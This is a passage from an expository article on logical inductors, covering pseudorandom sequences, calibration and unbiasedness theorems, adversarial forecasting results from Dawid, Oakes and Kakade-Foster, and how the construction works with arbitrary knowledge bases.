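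In this definition, a test gives each claim in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the test picks out an infinite subsequence. A program must be able to write out the formula for the nth weight in time polynomial in n. The formula can use the market's prices up to day n, provided that it depends on them continuously. A sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such test,

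(w₁t₁ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ) tends to p,

where wᵢ is the weight of the ith claim and tᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The tests need to use the prices because the market does more computation than any test could on its own. Suppose the prices of true claims were usually a little higher than those of false ones. A test that gave more weight to higher-priced claims would then measure a higher rate of truth, so the sequence would not be pseudorandom for that market, even if no fast program could detect the pattern without the prices.

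Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficiently computable sequence φ₁, φ₂, ... is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. The proof uses almost the same trader as the proof of provability induction, and the trader again holds at most one unsettled share at a time. Suppose p is 10%, but the price of φₙ on day n is 6 cents or less infinitely often. The trader buys at these prices and gradually reduces its orders to zero as the price rises from 6 to 8 cents.

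Each day the trader buys between 0 and 1 shares, an amount that depends continuously on the prices, and as before, its total purchases grow without limit. Its purchases therefore count as one of the tests, so about 10% of the shares it buys must pay out. Once this rate stays above 9%, a trader that has bought 10,000 shares has spent at most 800 dollars and earned at least 899 dollars, allowing for one unsettled share. Its profit of at least 99 dollars keeps growing as it buys more, so it exploits the market. If the prices were too high, a similar trader could sell instead.

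If the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, the inductor's probability on day n that the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7 tends to 10%. If the claims that 3↑ⁿ3 starts with a 1 are also pseudorandom, its probability on day n for the nth claim tends to 30.1%. The inductor can therefore learn both base rates and logical relations, which MIRI had found difficult to reconcile.

### When the right probability varies

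The claim "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7, or n is divisible by 3" is true for every multiple of 3 and for about a tenth of other numbers. It is therefore true for about 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 40%, of all n.

A predictor that assigned 40% to every claim would be calibrated, but a trader could easily make money from it. Over 300 days, the trader could buy a share of each of the 100 claims in which n is a multiple of 3, for a profit of 60 dollars. It could also sell a share of each of the other 200 claims for a total of 80 dollars and pay out only about 20, which would bring its total profit to about 120 dollars.

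| n | Claims true | Right probability | Trader's average profit at a price of 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 3 | 100% | 1 | 60 cents, by buying |
| Any other number | about 10% | 0.1 | 30 cents, by selling |

The sequence isn't pseudorandom with frequency 40%, because the rate is 100% on a test that gives weight only to multiples of 3. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general theorem, in which the right probability pₙ can change from one claim to the next. A fast program must be able to write out a formula for pₙ, and the formula can depend continuously on the prices. If the weighted average of pᵢ − tᵢ tends to zero on every test, then the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and pₙ tends to zero. In this example, pₙ is 1 when n is a multiple of 3 and 0.1 otherwise, so the inductor learns to give those probabilities.

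The general theorem also needs fewer tests, because it considers only patient ones, which put a limited amount of weight on the claims between day n and some later day f(n). It can therefore cover claims that come in large correlated groups, where the overall fraction of true claims may never converge. In a one-sided version, if the average of tᵢ is at least 8% in the long run on every patient test, then the price on day n can't repeatedly fall clearly below 8 cents, even if the claims have no exact rate.

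### Does the reference-class problem return?

The right probability depends on which tests are allowed, even though nobody has to choose a reference class for the inductor. Consider the claim "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7, or n has an odd number of prime factors", counting repeated factors. About half of all whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so about 55% of these claims are true. A test that can take time polynomial in n can factor n by trying every smaller number, so the right probability is 1 when the number of prime factors is odd and 0.1 when it is even. If tests could only take time polynomial in the number of digits of n, nobody knows how they could tell the two cases apart, and the sequence may well be pseudorandom for them with a frequency of 55%.

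This is less arbitrary than choosing a reference class by hand. The limit on the tests represents how much the reasoner can compute, and a reasoner who can factor n should give a different probability from one who can't. However, the theorem applies only in the long run. Before then, the order in which the traders are listed affects which reference class the inductor uses.

Irreducible patterns can also be defined without a market. The post *optimal predictor schemes pass a benford test* gives a version for questions drawn at random from a probability distribution. A test selects some of the questions, and the average difference between their answers and the fixed probability must be negligible. The post proves that an optimal predictor scheme, a different type of predictor, passes the corresponding Benford test.

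In practice, pseudorandomness is hard to prove for the sequences that mathematicians care about. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are sevens, let alone that no fast test can find a part of the sequence where the rate is different. Number theorists often make similar unproved assumptions when they treat facts about primes as independent chance events. The theorem does apply to some artificial sequences. A slow program can construct one by running the market and a growing number of the tests, and choosing each output so that none of the tests finds a lasting imbalance.

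The inductor works without a proof that a sequence is pseudorandom, because its prices depend only on what traders can exploit. If the digits of π turned out to have a pattern that a fast program could use, the 10% guarantee would no longer apply, but traders could profit from the pattern until the prices reflected it. A proof is therefore more useful for predicting the prices in advance than for running the inductor.

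### Conjectures that stand alone

All these results are about infinite sequences of claims, but people often want a probability for a single claim. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest judging a claim by the sequences it belongs to. For example, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to the sequence of claims "prg(n) = 17" and the sequence "prg(32) = n", where n varies. Good predictions for these sequences give some reason to trust the prediction for the single claim, but don't guarantee that it is good.

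This works less well for a claim like the Riemann hypothesis. We could compare it with other famous conjectures, but there are only a few dozen good examples, and no program can write out an infinite list of them. Repeating the same conjecture forever doesn't help either. If it is decidable, its rate of truth in that sequence is 0 or 1, so the theorem guarantees only that its price will eventually reach the right answer. The price before then may still be reasonable, because it has to fit with the prices of many related claims, but the theorem doesn't determine it.

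If the conjecture is undecidable, the theorem doesn't apply, because a pseudorandom sequence can contain only decidable claims. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers sequences in which some claims are undecidable, such as one that looks like random draws in which 30% of claims are provable, 50% are refutable and 20% are undecidable. When the post was written, its author knew of no algorithm that could pass this version of the test, and proved that no algorithm could meet a similar but stronger requirement.

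## When are its probabilities calibrated?

The results so far guarantee that a logical inductor learns certain patterns where they exist. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask the reverse, whether a pattern that the inductor's prices follow has to be real.

Calibration is one way to check probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated over a sequence of claims if, for every narrow band of probabilities it keeps using, such as a band around 30%, the fraction of true claims among those with forecasts in the band tends to a number inside the band. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) cites Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's finding that experienced weather forecasters do well on this measure.

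Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated even when one is more accurate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. The other says 50% every day and is also perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days. The average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

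A forecaster can also cheat to appear calibrated. Suppose she has given 80% to 100 claims, and only 70 of them were true. She then gives 80% to another 50 claims that she is certain are true. Her record at 80% becomes 120 out of 150, which is exactly 80%, but she achieved this by misstating her confidence in the last 50 claims.

### Unbiasedness

Unbiasedness is a stronger condition, and this trick fails it. The gap between the average forecast and the fraction of true claims must shrink to zero on each of many different selections of claims. If we select only the 50 claims that the cheating forecaster was sure of, her average forecast is 80% and the fraction of true claims is 100%. If we select only the odd days in the rainy town, the second forecaster is off by 50 percentage points.

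Calibration on a single selection of days proves very little. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, calls the goal of matching the overall average "too weak, on its face". Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, gives a rule that meets this goal almost perfectly. It forecasts 50% on the first day, and on every later day it forecasts the previous day's outcome with certainty. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the sum of the outcomes by more than 1/2, because each day's outcome cancels against the next day's forecast. Yet if it rains every other day, this forecaster is certain and wrong every day after the first.

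Calibration uses only selections that depend on the forecast, and these can also miss a pattern. Dawid considers a forecaster who has seen r rainy days out of n and gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that it will rain the next day. Suppose half of all days are rainy, but 80% of the days after a rainy day are rainy too. The forecasts settle near 50%, and it rains on about half of those days, so the forecaster is calibrated. But on days that follow rain, the forecasts are about 30 percentage points too low.

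Requiring forecasts to be unbiased on enough selections of days almost determines them. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strong criterion of this kind must agree in the long run. Suppose one forecaster kept giving probabilities of rain at least 10 points higher than another's. On the days when this happens, the fraction of rainy days can't match both forecasters' average probabilities, so at least one of them is biased on that selection. The values they agree on depend on how much information the forecasts take into account, much as the right probability for a digit of π depends on what the tests can compute.

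This argument relies on a test that can compare the two forecasts. It doesn't apply directly to two logical inductors, because a polynomial-time test of one market generally can't compute the other's prices.

### The Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster who has a fixed probability distribution over everything he might observe and who learns each day's outcome before making his next forecast. A selection of days is admissible if the decision to include each day uses only what the forecaster knows before its outcome. Dawid proves that, for any admissible selection that goes on forever, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the following event: the gap between his average forecast on the selected days and the fraction of events that occur on those days tends to zero.

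According to the forecaster's own probabilities, his expected error on each selected day is zero given what he knows at the time, so his errors on different days are uncorrelated and tend to cancel. After v selected days, his average error should typically be at most about 1/(2√v), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days. Dawid makes this argument rigorous using martingales, the standard mathematical model of a fair game.

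Dawid found the result disturbing because it requires a coherent forecaster to be certain that he will turn out to be calibrated, although no sensible person is. He thought this violated a version of Cromwell's law, and it made him less confident that coherence is always the right standard. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. After 1,000 days, the maximum has exceeded his number 800 times, which had almost no chance of happening under his own distribution. However, that distribution already specifies how he should respond to every possible record, and it still gives an even chance that tomorrow's maximum will exceed his next number. If he adjusts that number because of his record, he is no longer following the distribution, and Dawid counts this as incoherent.

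The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He pointed out that coherence is a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even if his forecasts soon turn out to be wrong. Kadane also objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit, and that no human could write down a complete distribution, since it would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology.

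The theorem is little help to someone predicting computations. A coherent forecaster who accepts PA already assigns probability 0 or 1 to every claim that PA can settle, so he is perfectly calibrated on those claims, but his calibration is not a useful model for anyone else. The theorem also concerns only what the forecaster believes about his record. A reasoner with limited time needs a guarantee about the actual truth values, which are fixed and do not depend on his beliefs.

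### An adversary who reads the forecast

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none would be. The proof imagines an opponent who knows each forecast before choosing the weather. For each forecast value, the opponent picks a different frequency and makes it rain that often on the days with that forecast, for example on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster is then miscalibrated at every value he keeps using.

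Dawid responded in the same year with an example that doesn't need chance, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every event with a forecast below 50% then occurs, and none of the others do. The average forecast is too low by more than 50 percentage points in the first group and too high by at least 50 points in the second. No forecaster can avoid this, because at least one group must contain infinitely many forecasts.

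*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses a game to show that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Two players take turns extending a sequence of rainy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wins if a given forecaster is calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and the second wins if it isn't. On every turn, the second player adds days that contradict the forecasts until the average error on the high or the low side reaches 25 percentage points. The first player can bring the error back down, but the second can always raise it again on the next turn, so the second player always wins. In topology, this means that the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a negligible set.

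Belot's result has less force for mathematical facts. The truth values of a computable list of decidable claims form a computable sequence, and there are only countably many computable sequences. Any countable set of sequences is negligible in the same topological sense, so a forecaster could fail on typical sequences and still do well on all the sequences of truth values it would face here.

The adversary is harder to dismiss, because if the forecaster is computable, so is the adversary's sequence. Vovk remarks that this is odd, since another program could predict the sequence perfectly, yet the forecaster's own program is always on the wrong side of one half. Arithmetic contains this adversary as the sentences χₙ, each of which states that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. So no computable predictor of arithmetic can be calibrated on every list of claims if we judge it by a sharp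 cut at 50%.

### Hiding the forecast or blurring the test

One solution is to randomise the forecast so that nature can't predict it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who does this can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever nature does. Suppose he tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. If nature has to fix the weather before the toss, it can't arrange for rain on just the 49% days. Nature can still make rain too frequent on both kinds of day, but the forecaster will see this in his record and raise his forecasts. Belot points out that the coin doesn't help if nature can choose the weather after the forecast is announced.

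A logical inductor can't use this solution. It is a deterministic program, and the sentences it prices can refer to its output.

The other solution is to change the test. Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use tests that give each forecast p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, where the weight changes gradually with p. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if, for every such test,

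(w(p₁)(t₁ − p₁) + ... + w(pₙ)(tₙ − pₙ)) / n tends to 0,

where tᵢ is 1 if the ith event happens and 0 otherwise. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can achieve this on every sequence, including the adversary's.

The algorithm is easiest to follow for events with two outcomes. It places grid points at 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%, and splits each forecast between the two nearest points. A forecast of 55% counts as one quarter at 40% and three quarters at 60%. At each grid point, the algorithm keeps a running total of that point's share of the errors t − p (outcome minus forecast). Suppose the total is +3 at 40%, where events have happened more often than forecast, and −1 at 60%, where they have happened less often. At 55%, the weighted totals cancel, because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1, so the algorithm forecasts 55%.

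This choice limits how fast the errors can grow. The squares of the two totals add up to 10 before the forecast, and afterwards to about 10.13 if the event happens or about 10.19 if it doesn't. Because the totals cancel at the chosen forecast, neither outcome can raise the sum by more than 1. (If the totals don't cancel anywhere, a forecast of 0% or 100% also works.) After 10,000 days the squares add up to at most 10,000, so no total is larger than 100, an average of 0.01 per day. Kakade and Foster prove a similar bound for any number of outcomes, using Brouwer's theorem to find the forecast.

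Against the adversary, a weakly calibrated forecaster has to stay close to 50% nearly all the time, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. A sharp cut at 50% would still separate the events that happen from those that don't. A gradual test gives nearly the same weight to 49.9% and 50.1%, so it mixes the two groups, and about half of the combined events happen.

Rounding the forecasts at random recovers calibration in the ordinary sense. Given a public forecast of 0.8606, Kakade and Foster suggest using 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. Even an adversary who knows the forecast to within a hundredth cannot prevent calibration. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) confirms that deterministic procedures can guarantee both weak calibration and the closely related smooth calibration.

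Vovk restates the idea as a bet against a sceptic whose order must change continuously with the price. The forecaster can then always set a price that keeps the sceptic's capital from growing, for the same reason that MarketMaker can always price a single sentence. Logical inductors rely on this continuity to handle sentences about their own prices.

### Recurring calibration and recurring unbiasedness

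Logical prediction is harder than weather forecasting for two reasons. The inductor may have to assign a probability to one claim before it learns whether the previous one is true, and its probabilities must pass tests that can use those same probabilities and anything else a fast program can compute.

The calibration theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues uses bands with sloping edges. For a band from a to b with an edge of width δ, a price has weight 0 outside the band and weight 1 once it is at least δ inside it, and the weight rises in a straight line in between. In a band from 75% to 85% with edges one point wide, a price of 75.4% has weight 0.4. The theorem, called recurring calibration, has these conditions:

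1. φ₁, φ₂, ... is an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims.
2. a and b are fractions, and the edge widths δ₁, δ₂, ... are an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions.
3. The weights of the prices Pₙ(φₙ) in the band add up to infinity.

The running fraction of true claims, with each claim counted by its weight, has a limit point between a and b. This means that the fraction keeps coming back arbitrarily close to some value in that range. If the fraction converges, that value is its limit.

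Recurring unbiasedness extends this to other selections. The claims must again be decidable and form an efficiently computable sequence. The selection can be any test of the kind used to define pseudorandom sequences, with weights wᵢ and truth values tᵢ as before. The theorem states that

(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + ... + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ)

has 0 as a limit point, and tends to 0 if it converges at all. Choosing the weights of a band gives the calibration theorem. Choosing the claims whose number is a multiple of 3 would expose the predictor that gave 40% to every claim in the earlier example.

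A bias can't last, because a trader could exploit it. Suppose that from some day on, the average price of the claims so far is always at least 10 points above the fraction that are true. After 1,000 claims, the trader starts selling 1/100,000 of a share in each of the next 100,000 claims, which is one share in total. By the end of this batch, the prices of all 101,000 claims total at least 10,100 dollars more than the claims are worth. The first 1,000 claims account for at most 1,000 dollars of that, so the batch accounts for at least 9,100 dollars, and the trader gains at least 9.1 cents. Once the knowledge base has settled the whole batch, the trader begins a much longer one. By repeating this, it makes profits that grow without limit.

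This trader needs the bias to be present at the end of every batch. If the bias keeps changing direction, a batch may end at the wrong moment, and the trader loses. So the theorem guarantees only that the bias repeatedly returns to zero.

Dawid saw no guarantee that a forecaster who abandons coherence to correct his record would be better calibrated. A logical inductor is not fully coherent on any day, and it corrects its prices when traders find a bias. Recurring unbiasedness is a guarantee of the kind he found missing, but it covers fewer ways of selecting forecasts than his theorem, which allows any rule that uses only past information.

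### Claims that share one answer

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence called "clusters" to show how the bias can keep changing direction. Its claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in the kth block is equivalent to the claim that the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even. As far as anyone knows, no fast method predicts these digits, so the right probability for a claim in a late block is 50%.

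The fraction of true claims never settles near 50%, because each block contains about nine tenths of all the claims up to its end. At that point, at least 90% of the claims are true if the block's digit is even, and at most about 10% are true if it is odd. The table shows the results for one possible run of digits.

| Block | Claims in block | Digit | True claims so far | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
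| 1 | 1 | even | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | odd | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | even | 101 of 111 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | even | 1,101 of 1,111 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | odd | 1,101 of 11,111 | 9.9% |
| 6 | 100,000 | even | 101,101 of 111,111 | 91.0% |

A predictor that always says 50% is off by at least 40 percentage points at the end of every block from the second onwards. It looks calibrated only briefly, when the fraction crosses 50%, and recurring unbiasedness guarantees nothing more than these crossings. For example, the fraction falls through 50% at claim 2,202, during block 5, and rises through 50% at claim 20,020, during block 6.

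A trader can't exploit the poor record, because the thousands of claims in a block all depend on one digit that it can't predict. After block 4, almost all the claims so far have been true, so a trader might conclude that 50 cents is too cheap. If it spreads the purchase of one share over block 5, it loses 50 cents because the digit is odd. It would have gained 50 cents if the digit had been even.

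Garrabrant and colleagues explain why judging conditional probabilities instead would not help much. Once a predictor knows that the first claim in a block is true, it should be certain of the rest, and we could check that it is. But people nearly always want the unconditional probability of a claim, and calculating that requires a conditional probability for every possible combination of answers to the earlier claims. For the 30th claim there are 2²⁹ combinations, or about 537 million, and small errors in so many terms could make the result worthless.

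The inductor's prices for the clusters tend to 50%, provided that the digits are unpredictable. This follows from the earlier theorem about patient tests, in which no single huge block can outweigh everything before it. The calibration theorems can't prove this, because a predictor's record on the clusters looks equally bad whether or not its prices are sensible.

### What counts as good feedback

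The oscillation comes from pricing thousands of claims before learning the answer to any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias does tend to zero on selections where each answer is available before the next price is due. The theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, uses a deferral function f, which gives the days on which selected claims may come. Its conditions are:

1. The claims are decidable and form an efficiently computable sequence.
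2. The weights form a test of the same kind as before, with a total that grows to infinity.
3. f is strictly increasing, f(n) is always greater than n, and a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
4. Only claims on days f(1), f(2), f(3), ... have a weight above zero.
5. A program can find out whether the claim on day f(n) is true within a constant multiple of f(n + 1) steps.

The fifth condition, good feedback, is that a polynomial-time trader can calculate how each selected claim turned out by the next selected day, even if the knowledge base hasn't reached it. If the nth claim takes 2ⁿ steps to settle, selecting days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 satisfies the condition.

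Feedback lets a trader reinvest its winnings. Vovk states a general result for bets that pay out at once. A sceptic can bet so that her capital never becomes negative, and either the average error tends to zero or her capital grows without limit. For example, a trader can profit from prices that are 10 percentage points too low by spending no more than a small, fixed share of its wealth on each bet. Suppose it starts with 1 dollar and each time buys 0.05 shares for every dollar it has. If the proportion of claims that turn out true is 10 percentage points above their average price over the first 4,000 bets, algebra shows that its wealth has grown by a factor of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After 10,000 such bets, the factor is at least e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

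If an average error of 10 points keeps coming back, this trader's wealth at those moments grows without bound, even if the average error returns to zero in between. That would exploit the market, so the error can't keep coming back. A second trader, which sells instead of buying, rules out prices that are too high in the same way.

The same strategy would be ruinous within a block of the clusters. Buying 0.05 shares per dollar in each of 1,000 claims, at 50 cents a share, would cost 25 times the trader's wealth, and all 1,000 bets would win or lose together. The trader can't scale each bet to its current wealth, because it won't know that wealth until someone has calculated the digit.

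Some selections from the clusters do allow good feedback, but they are extremely sparse. After a claim from block 4, the next selected day has to be late enough for a program to have calculated the Ack(4,4)th digit of π, so the next selected claim comes from a far later block with its own digit. Each digit therefore counts at most once, like a single coin toss, and the average price and the fraction of true claims have to converge.

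### Dates, coverage and sharpness

All these theorems describe the long run, and none gives a day by which the bias must be below 5 points. Stronger guarantees exist for forecasters who learn every outcome promptly. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that several randomised methods reduce calibration error beyond a tolerance chosen in advance at a rate of 1/√T after T forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts cut that excess to a tenth. They also prove that in general no method can improve on this rate. No comparable rate exists for a logical inductor, because it may have to wait arbitrarily long to learn an outcome.

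Even when answers arrive promptly, achieving a low rate of calibration error may take too much computation if there are many possible outcomes. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade prove that an efficient algorithm with a low rate of weak calibration error would yield an efficient algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria, which are stable combinations of strategies in a game. Every problem in the large class PPAD would then be solvable in polynomial time, which they consider unlikely.

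The guarantees also concern one sequence at a time, with the nth claim judged by its price on day n. They don't imply that about 30% of all the sentences priced at 30 cents today are true. On any given day, for example, the published algorithm still prices infinitely many theorems at 0. The questions a person asks may not form a sequence that a fast program could write out, and the guarantees don't apply to undecidable questions.

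The theorems also don't require confident forecasts. In the town where it rains every other day, unbiasedness rules out forecasting 50% every day, because a fast test can pick out the odd days. If the rain depended on digits of π that no fast test could predict, forecasting 50% every day would pass every test, and so would the forecasts of someone who had calculated the digits. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster knows the answers or only how often the answer is yes.

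## Does it work with any knowledge base?

Most of the guarantees so far concern a knowledge base that gradually lists the theorems of PA, but the algorithm doesn't depend on that choice. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a single construction gives a computable market meeting the logical induction criterion for every knowledge base. The knowledge base affects the prices only through Budgeter, which uses the sentences established so far to determine which worlds are still possible. A programmer can therefore build an inductor for a different subject by changing only the list of facts.

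The list must be one that a program can produce, but it can cover any subject and doesn't have to come from a systematic search for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The list could even stay empty forever, in which case nothing would settle "1 + 1 = 2", and its price would tend to some value strictly between 0 and 1.

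The sentences don't have to be true either. If PA is consistent, we can add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" without causing a contradiction. An inductor with this knowledge base becomes certain that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will eventually stop. For any given number of steps, it also becomes certain that the search won't stop within that many. The theorems about calibration and learning relate prices to what the knowledge base establishes, so satisfying them doesn't correct a false axiom.

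### Why universality matters

The criterion is much easier to meet for one knowledge base than for all of them, because it doesn't restrict how a market arrives at its prices. A programmer who has the program that generates a particular list of facts can copy it into the predictor. The predictor can then produce a logical inductor's prices for that list without reading any of the facts it receives. Those prices would be useless for a different list.

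A predictor with perfect foreknowledge can fail the criterion. Suppose there is an endless row of lamps, all of them on, and the state of one more lamp is added to the knowledge base each day. A predictor built with the information that every lamp is on always prices "lamp n is off" at 0. On day n, a trader buys n shares of "lamp n + 1 is off" at that price. The knowledge base hasn't yet ruled out a world where that lamp is off, and in that world the trader is worth n dollars. The next day the shares are worthless, but they cost nothing. Across all days and possible worlds, the trader's net worth never falls below 0 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market even though its prices were always correct.

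A logical inductor's price for "lamp n + 1 is off" on day n also tends to 0, by provability induction, but not on a predictable schedule. If a trader could calculate, for any given level, a day after which the price would stay below it, the trader could buy larger and larger numbers of shares while spending less than a dollar in total.

The same problem affects the limiting probabilities of a logical inductor over PA. If a market used them as prices from the first day, a trader could collect free shares in claims that PA refutes but the knowledge base doesn't yet rule out. One participant in an online discussion found this troubling for the criterion. Another, who had worked on the problem, found it puzzling but "far from damning", and described a weaker criterion that allows such constant prices.

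That researcher was recalling unpublished work on the weaker criterion, and credited most of the proof to Sam Eisenstat. As the researcher remembered it, if a rule for turning a knowledge base's history into prices meets the weaker criterion for every knowledge base, it also meets the original criterion for every knowledge base. The theorem may have needed further technical assumptions. The researcher concluded that the 2016 paper should have defined its criterion for all knowledge bases at once, because universality is what makes the method interesting.

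The lamp example suggests why the two versions might agree. A rule that has to work for every knowledge base can't safely price "lamp n + 1 is off" at 0, because another knowledge base could begin with the same n days and then include an unlit lamp n + 1, in which case the trader's free shares would pay out. This is only an intuition, but the published theorem doesn't depend on it, since it already covers every knowledge base under the original criterion.

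### Adding an axiom

Suppose an inductor works from PA and someone wants to accept a further axiom ψ. One option is to add ψ to the knowledge base and run the algorithm again. Another is to use the existing prices to calculate conditional probabilities:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ).

On a given day, this formula can give a probability above 100%. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" applies to these sentences, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, making the conditional probability 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 100%. They prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added, so all the guarantees carry over to the new theory.

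The reason is that a trader can place a bet that is cancelled if ψ is false. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ. Each trade is worth 20 cents, so the bet costs nothing to place.

| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.4 shares of ψ sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
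| ψ true, φ true | +$1 | −40 cents | +60 cents |
| ψ true, φ false | 0 | −40 cents | −40 cents |

When ψ is true, the trader gains or loses exactly as much as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use such bets to exploit the original ones. (A full proof also has to deal with the cap and with very low prices for ψ.)

The theorem also covers infinitely many axioms, as long as a fast program can list them. On day n, the prices are conditioned on the first n axioms. An inductor that starts with an empty knowledge base can become an inductor for PA in this way. It may disagree with one that had PA's theorems in its knowledge base from the start, because two logical inductors for the same theory can assign different limiting probabilities to undecidable sentences.

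Garrabrant's post *Universal Inductors* describes a version in which one market works with every consistent knowledge base. Each day the market has a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where each bit represents the truth of one basic sentence. Its own knowledge base is empty. We can use it with another knowledge base by conditioning each day's distribution on the sentences that knowledge base has established by that day. The same market can therefore give us an inductor for PA and another for ZFC.

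Unlike the published algorithm's prices, these distributions satisfy the laws of probability every day. They can because the laws apply only to combinations made with "and", "or" and "not", whose consequences a program can check. The post gives its claims informally and without proofs, though it notes that the mathematics is close to that of the 2016 paper. It leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors must agree up to a constant factor.

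### Undecidable sentences and observations

The usual way of conditioning on a sentence is undefined if the sentence has probability 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, therefore treat non-dogmatism as one requirement for learning from new information. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, meaning that the limiting probability of a sentence is above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it.

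The proof uses a trader with 1 dollar to spend. It spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another share when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. It can never lose more than its dollar. If the price of an undecidable sentence tended to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares. Some possible world always remains in which φ is true and each share is worth a dollar, so the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader that bets on "not φ" prevents the price from tending to 1.

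Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound on how close the limit can get to 0 or 1. If the theory doesn't refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where P∞ is the limiting probability, C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence, and κ(φ) measures, in bits, the shortest instructions that make a fixed universal computer write out φ. The distance from 1 has the same lower bound if the theory doesn't prove φ. For a sentence that takes 20 bits to describe, the bound is about C divided by a million, and each further 10 bits makes it about a thousand times smaller.

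Within these bounds, the criterion doesn't determine how likely an undecidable sentence is. A designer can make the price of a chosen undecidable sentence tend to 70 cents by adding a trader with a much larger budget than the others, which buys the sentence below that price and sells it above. The result is still a logical inductor, and the same method works for any other price between $0 and $1.

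Logical inductors also satisfy uniform non-dogmatism, the stronger requirement for theories with infinitely many axioms. Suppose an inductor's theory includes a symbol "∈" but no axioms about it. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor still gives a positive limiting probability to the claim that "∈" satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the inductor by buying the claim "the first n axioms are all true" for larger and larger n as its price falls, because all the trader's shares pay out in some possible world.

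Undecidable sentences can also represent observations. Suppose we add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for a bit of data that the theory doesn't determine. With unlimited computing time, the inductor would dominate Solomonoff's universal semimeasure on strings of these bits, so it would predict the data at least as well as his method, apart from a constant amount of error.

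The reverse is false, because logical inductors do much better on some strings. An infinite string of bits can assign a truth value to every sentence of arithmetic, with the nth bit marking the nth sentence true or false. If the string marks every theorem of PA true and settles every other sentence without a contradiction, it describes a completion of PA. By uniform non-dogmatism, the inductor gives the set of these strings a positive limiting probability. The universal semimeasure gives the set probability 0, because otherwise a program that used random numbers could generate a completion of PA with positive probability, which Garrabrant and colleagues note is impossible.

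This is also why conditioning the universal semimeasure on more and more axioms of PA cannot produce a good predictor of arithmetic. The joint probability of those axioms tends to 0, and the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

The comparison with Solomonoff's method is about the limit, which no program can calculate, so an inductor's predictions of the data could be poor on any given day. Real observations also don't meet the requirement that a program can produce the knowledge base in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one can build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't cover this in their paper.

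### When the knowledge base contradicts itself

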